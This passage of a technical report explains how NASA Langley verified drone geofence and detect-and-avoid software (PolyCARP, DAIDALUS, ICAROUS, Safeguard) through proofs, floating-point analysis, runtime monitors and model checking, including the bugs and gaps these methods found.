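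Consiglio and colleagues report such proofs for the parts of ICAROUS that detect conflicts and compute ranges of safe manoeuvres, but not for the optimiser that picks a manoeuvre from those ranges. For traffic, the proofs cover how DAIDALUS, the detect-and-avoid library, checks whether two aircraft are well clear now, predicts future violations and computes ranges of unsafe manoeuvres. The prediction assumes straight flight, so it can be wrong if an intruder turns, even though the theorem still holds.

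For geofences, the proofs concern PolyCARP, the polygon library inside ICAROUS. Langley proved correct the functions that calculate directly whether a straight path meets a polygon. A simpler method, testing the drone's projected position at one-second intervals, could miss a violation because a drone flying at 10 metres per second could cut across a corner of a no-fly zone between two tests. NASA's *PolyCARP* page publishes the proofs with the code, so outsiders can check them.

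### Two ways to test whether a drone is inside

Engineers call PolyCARP's edge-counting test ray casting. Its line, or ray, runs from the drone towards the top of the map, and an odd number of crossings normally puts the drone inside. Let s be the drone's position and pᵢ and pᵢ₊₁ the two ends of an edge. Narkawicz, Muñoz and Dutle (2018), in *The MINERVA Software Development Process*, give the theorem that the crossing test returns "true" if and only if there are numbers r ≥ 0 and 0 ≤ t ≤ 1 such that

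(1 − t)pᵢ + t pᵢ₊₁ = s + (0, r)

The left side is a point on the edge, and the right side is a point on the ray at distance r from the drone. The test reports a crossing exactly when the edge and the ray share a point, except that the function returns an error if the edge runs along the ray.

The theorem covers only single edges, and a test that is correct for each edge can still give the wrong answer for the whole polygon. For example, a drone at (0, 0) is inside a diamond-shaped fence with corners at (1, 0), (0, 1), (−1, 0) and (0, −1). The ray passes through the top corner, which belongs to two edges. The test correctly reports both, so the count is two and the odd-or-even rule wrongly places the drone outside.

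Young and colleagues credit PVS with exposing geometries that caused problems for Safeguard's algorithms, but don't list them. When a ray from a drone inside the polygon passes through a corner, it can be counted as crossing two edges, and the drone is then judged to be outside. PolyCARP avoids this error by shifting the corners slightly so that the ray crosses only one edge. It also checks that the corners are in counterclockwise order, that no two separate edges nearly touch and that no corner is too sharp.

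The winding number is a different test, which adds up how far the fence turns around the drone. It divides the map into four quadrants centred on the drone, numbered counterclockwise from the top right. An edge scores 0 if it stays in one quadrant, 1 if it moves counterclockwise into the next, and 2 if it reaches the opposite quadrant by passing counterclockwise around the drone. Clockwise moves score −1 or −2. For the same diamond, the scores are:

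| Edge | Quadrants | Score |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) to (0, 1) | 1 to 1 | 0 |
| (0, 1) to (−1, 0) | 1 to 2 | 1 |
| (−1, 0) to (0, −1) | 2 to 4 | 2 |
| (0, −1) to (1, 0) | 4 to 1 | 1 |

The total is 4, which means the point is inside, whereas a total of 0 would mean it is outside. The winding number gives the right answer here without moving any corners. Safeguard uses both methods.

The proofs do not establish the most basic claim, that a total of 0 always means the drone is outside. *Provably Correct Floating-Point Implementation of a Point-in-Polygon Algorithm*, by Moscato, Titolo and colleagues, assumes it, based on a PVS proof that the winding-number algorithm always agrees with another point-in-polygon algorithm. A direct proof might need the Jordan curve theorem, which states that a closed curve that does not cross itself divides the plane into an inside and an outside. Dill and colleagues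 describe the same obstacle for ray casting. Nobody seriously doubts the claim, so the missing proof is more a gap in the computer-checked argument than a risk to a drone.

### From exact numbers to rounded ones

The PVS proofs use real numbers with unlimited precision, but computers round. *Eliminating Unstable Tests in Floating-Point Programs* (2018) explains how a rounding error in PolyCARP can send the program down the wrong branch of an "if" statement, which can make it report that the drone is on the wrong side of the fence.

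Moscato and colleagues found a case in which exact arithmetic puts the drone outside a polygon but the rounded calculation puts it inside. One edge of the polygon runs from (1, 1) to (3, 2), and the drone is at about (2.0000000000000002, 1.5). If the units are metres, the drone is much less than an atom's width from the edge, and GPS errors are far larger than that. It is more troubling that the score for a single edge can be wrong even when the drone is far from that edge. The researchers mention a conjecture that such errors cancel out over the whole polygon, but they knew of no proof.

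They made every comparison stricter. Suppose the rounding error in x is at most e. The original program tests whether x ≥ 0. The new one returns yes if x ≥ e, no if x < −e, and a warning otherwise. When x is the difference between two coordinates that each lie between −1,000 and 1,000, e is about 3.6 × 10⁻¹². The team generated C code from the PVS specification and proved that whenever the code doesn't return a warning, it returns the winding number that exact arithmetic would give. A guard could treat the warning as a violation with very few false alarms, because so few positions would trigger it.

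DAIDALUS had the same gap between exact and rounded arithmetic. Ferreira, Moscato and colleagues addressed it for the definition of well clear in *A provably correct floating-point implementation of Well Clear Avionics Concepts*.

Langley relied on testing to check that Safeguard's code matched its specification. Most functions have the same name in both, so an engineer can compare them by eye. The team also ran the specification and the code on 500 polygons with 200 points each. Wherever the two disagreed about a point, the test checked that the point lay very close to an edge. Dill and colleagues accept that complete assurance is impossible here, and aim to show that rounding does no practical harm.

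### Four bugs in code written from proved algorithms

Narkawicz and colleagues ran a test of the same size on PolyCARP. Programmers had translated its proved specifications by hand into Java, C++ and Python, and the comparison revealed four bugs:

- A Java loop skipped the last edge of the polygon. In one test, the code suggested a recovery point about 700 metres away when the correct one was 2 metres away.
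- A C++ loop also stopped one step early, so the program rejected some valid polygons.
- When a C++ function found no acceptable recovery point, it returned the last one it had rejected instead of the drone's own position.
- A condition in the Java and C++ versions compared a direction with itself, so it was always true.

The proofs were sound throughout, but a drone flying the Java version could still have headed for a point 700 metres away. After the repairs, all 500 test polygons passed, but they are variations on only 18 basic shapes.

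### One requirement from English to a C monitor

The Monitoring ICAROUS project dealt with a different question: whether the running software meets requirements that people have written in English. Dutle, Titolo and colleagues (2020), in *From Requirements to Autonomous Flight*, considered it impractical to prove a system as complex as ICAROUS correct in full. They planned to generate monitors that check its behaviour during flight, and followed one requirement through the process:

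1. **English.** In flight, the drone must stay at least 250 feet from an intruder horizontally or 50 feet vertically.
2. **Structured English.** The engineer enters the requirement in FRET, the Formal Requirements Elicitation Tool, which accepts only sentences built from fixed fields. In flight mode, the aircraft shall always satisfy "horizontal distance > 250 or vertical distance > 50".
3. **Temporal logic.** FRET translates the sentence into a formula about a sequence of moments. In simplified form, it is H(flying → (d > 250 ∨ z > 50)), where d and z are the two distances and H means "at every moment so far".
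4. **Monitor.** A tool called Ogma converts the formula into Copilot, a language for writing monitors, and Copilot generates C code.
5. **Integration.** Ogma also generates an application that collects the distances from ICAROUS's message bus and handles any violations the monitor reports.

An intruder 240 feet away horizontally and 60 feet away vertically satisfies the formula. If the vertical distance shrinks to 40 feet, the intruder no longer satisfies it, and the monitor alerts the operator.

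The second step slightly changed the requirement. At exactly 250 feet, the drone satisfies the English version but not the formula. The difference is harmless because the formula is stricter, but it shows that a person still has to check the translation from ordinary English.

This monitor also trips only after the drone has lost separation, which is useful for finding faults in ICAROUS but too late to trigger a fallback. The project was still in progress in 2020. One practical problem was that new requirements meant installing new code on the drone before each flight, so the researchers suggested preinstalling common monitors with adjustable limits.

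Companies have since adopted parts of the process. Brat's *Ames Autonomous Systems Assurance* lists Lockheed and GE among FRET's users, but the only Ogma users it names are universities in Spain.

### Checking the generated code

A monitor is useful only if Copilot generates the right C code. Scott, Perez and colleagues built CopilotVerifier, a tool that proves this separately for each monitor (*Trustworthy Runtime Verification via Bisimulation (Extended Experience Report)*, 2026). The tool shows that the Copilot and C versions start in matching states, and that from any pair of matching states, one step on the same inputs triggers the same alerts and leads to another matching pair. The two versions therefore behave identically for as long as they run.

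The tool exposed several bugs in Copilot, including unsafe use of memory and a function that gave the sign of zero as 1 instead of 0. The developers fixed them. The tool also verified a monitor for well-clear violations, proving the central claim in less than a second. But by default it checks only that the C code performs the same floating-point operations in the same order, so it cannot show that rounding is harmless.

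Langley flew verified Copilot monitors on drones to warn of dangerous mode changes, such as switching to autopilot without a GPS signal. These are probably the monitors that checked mode changes in Langley's risk-based guard. The team had a proof that the monitors' C code was correct, but used randomised tests and measurements to show that it stayed within fixed time and memory limits. The lack of a timing proof matters for a guard because a correct warning can still come too late.

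Scott and colleagues also list what engineers still have to trust. The proof covers code compiled without optimisation, although the drone may fly an optimised version. It also assumes that the functions responding to an alert do not interfere with the monitor's memory.

### Model checking ICAROUS's decisions

In 2024, Langley's Laura Humphrey and César Muñoz used a model checker called Spin to examine how the parts of ICAROUS work together (*Preliminary Application of Formal Verification to an Autonomy Architecture for Unmanned Aircraft*). Spin, which engineers had previously applied to Mars mission software, explores every sequence of states that a simplified model can go through. If any sequence breaks a rule, Spin reports the steps that led there.

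Humphrey and Muñoz started from a known problem in ICAROUS, which was supposed to start the planned route automatically after take-off. The trigger never fired, and the developers had added code to start the route by hand. Humphrey and Muñoz modelled the decision application, the application that follows the route, and the simulator that runs both. In their model, the flight plan had a fixed length, and the drone took one to three time steps to reach each waypoint. They left out traffic and geofences.

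Fixing each error revealed the next:

| Error | Effect | Fix |
|---|---|---|
| The take-off code never recorded that the drone was in flight | The route never started and the software looped forever | Record the change when take-off ends |
| The route code counted as finished as soon as it ran | It kept restarting and sending the flight plan again | Send the plan once and keep the code active |
| When landing took over, the software skipped the route code's closing steps | The route stayed marked as active | Run the closing steps first |

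The rule ◇(mission state = flight), where ◇ means "at some point", exposed the first error. The corrected model satisfied this rule and the others the researchers checked. Checking some longer rules, which covered every waypoint in order, involved too many possible states for Spin to explore fully.

They then made the same changes in an experimental version of ICAROUS, which passed 43 of the developers' 44 integration tests. The failed test involved the traffic monitor, which was not in the model, so the changes were not ready for use.

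All three errors were in the logic that decides which module runs, outside the proved mathematics of DAIDALUS and PolyCARP. This simulation ran the modules one after another. Real flights are harder to model because the modules run at the same time and exchange messages in an unpredictable order, which had already made some integration tests fail occasionally.

### The data Safeguard depends on

Safeguard's proofs hold for whatever position and fence coordinates it receives, even if those coordinates are wrong. An error of 0.001 degrees in the latitude of a fence corner moves that corner by about 111 metres, and the software would then enforce the wrong boundary.

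Langley handled the fence data under the standards that airlines use for navigation databases and airport maps. These standards cover accuracy, resolution, traceability, timeliness, completeness and format. They also define three data processing assurance levels, from 1 (strictest) to 3, which indicate the confidence required that nothing has corrupted the data in storage or transmission. Level 1 corresponds to design assurance levels A and B for software. Langley assumed level 1 for its research, but expected the requirement to vary with mission risk.

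The team chose Locata, a system of small ground transmitters, as the second position source, which had to work without GPS. Locata limits where the drone can fly, since someone has to install transmitters at each site. Langley used it as a proof of concept and planned to evaluate alternatives. The 2020 competition version used two GPS sources instead.

Langley developed Safeguard's software under NASA's Class B rules, which apply to mission-critical software for uncrewed spaceflight. The rules required detailed requirements, a risk assessment, and extensive verification and quality checks. Dill and colleagues describe this work as similar but not identical to the work DO-178C requires for airliners. The Class B work did not cover the hardware, which was ordinary commercial equipment.

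The size of Safeguard's buffer depends on modelling and measurement, because no proof in PVS can establish how far a real drone travels after losing power. In 2017, Young and colleagues hoped that a few numbers for each type of drone would describe its fall well enough, without a full aerodynamic model.

### What each program proved, tested or assumed

The table lists the main evidence for each program. "Tested" means that engineers tried the layer in simulation or in flight, not that they showed it to be reliable.

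| Layer | Safeguard | ICAROUS | EVAA | Auto GCAS | Guardrails |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithm | Core parts proved | Detection and safe ranges proved, optimiser not | Tested | Tested | Proved for a simplified jet |
| Code | Tested against the specification | Mostly tested, one fence test proved in C | Tested | Tested | Tested |
| Timing and integration | Tested | Partly model-checked, then tested | Tested, with faults found in flight | Tested | Tested |
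| Input data | Fence data handled to airline standards, position cross-checked | Assumed accurate, apart from stated errors | Checked in flight by the integrity manager | Small map errors covered by a buffer | Assumed accurate |
| Fallback's effect | Measured in two falls | Tested, but the autopilot once flew too slowly | Tested, but depends on the autopilot | Tested in more than 1,600 recoveries | Tested in 14 scenarios, with wind left out of the model |

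One objection is that proving the core establishes little about the whole aircraft, and the flight record supports this. Wind carried a falling drone farther than expected, a slow octocopter could not turn out of a light aircraft's way, and EVAA's speed commands made a helicopter pitch up and down. None of these problems came from an error in a proved theorem. This counts in favour of the proofs, but it also means that they did not address what went wrong.

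The programs can reasonably reply that they concentrated their proofs on the guard, which limits the harm that unproved parts can do, and never set out to prove the whole aircraft safe. Proof also covers every case within its assumptions, including those a tester might not think of. Langley used the proved specification as the standard for finding the four PolyCARP bugs.

The reply is stronger for Safeguard than for ICAROUS, because ICAROUS's detours also depend on a working autopilot and on decision logic that has not been proved correct. Spin found three errors in that logic. For ICAROUS, another proof about polygons would therefore be less useful than a model of its modules running at the same time, which Humphrey and Muñoz planned to build next.
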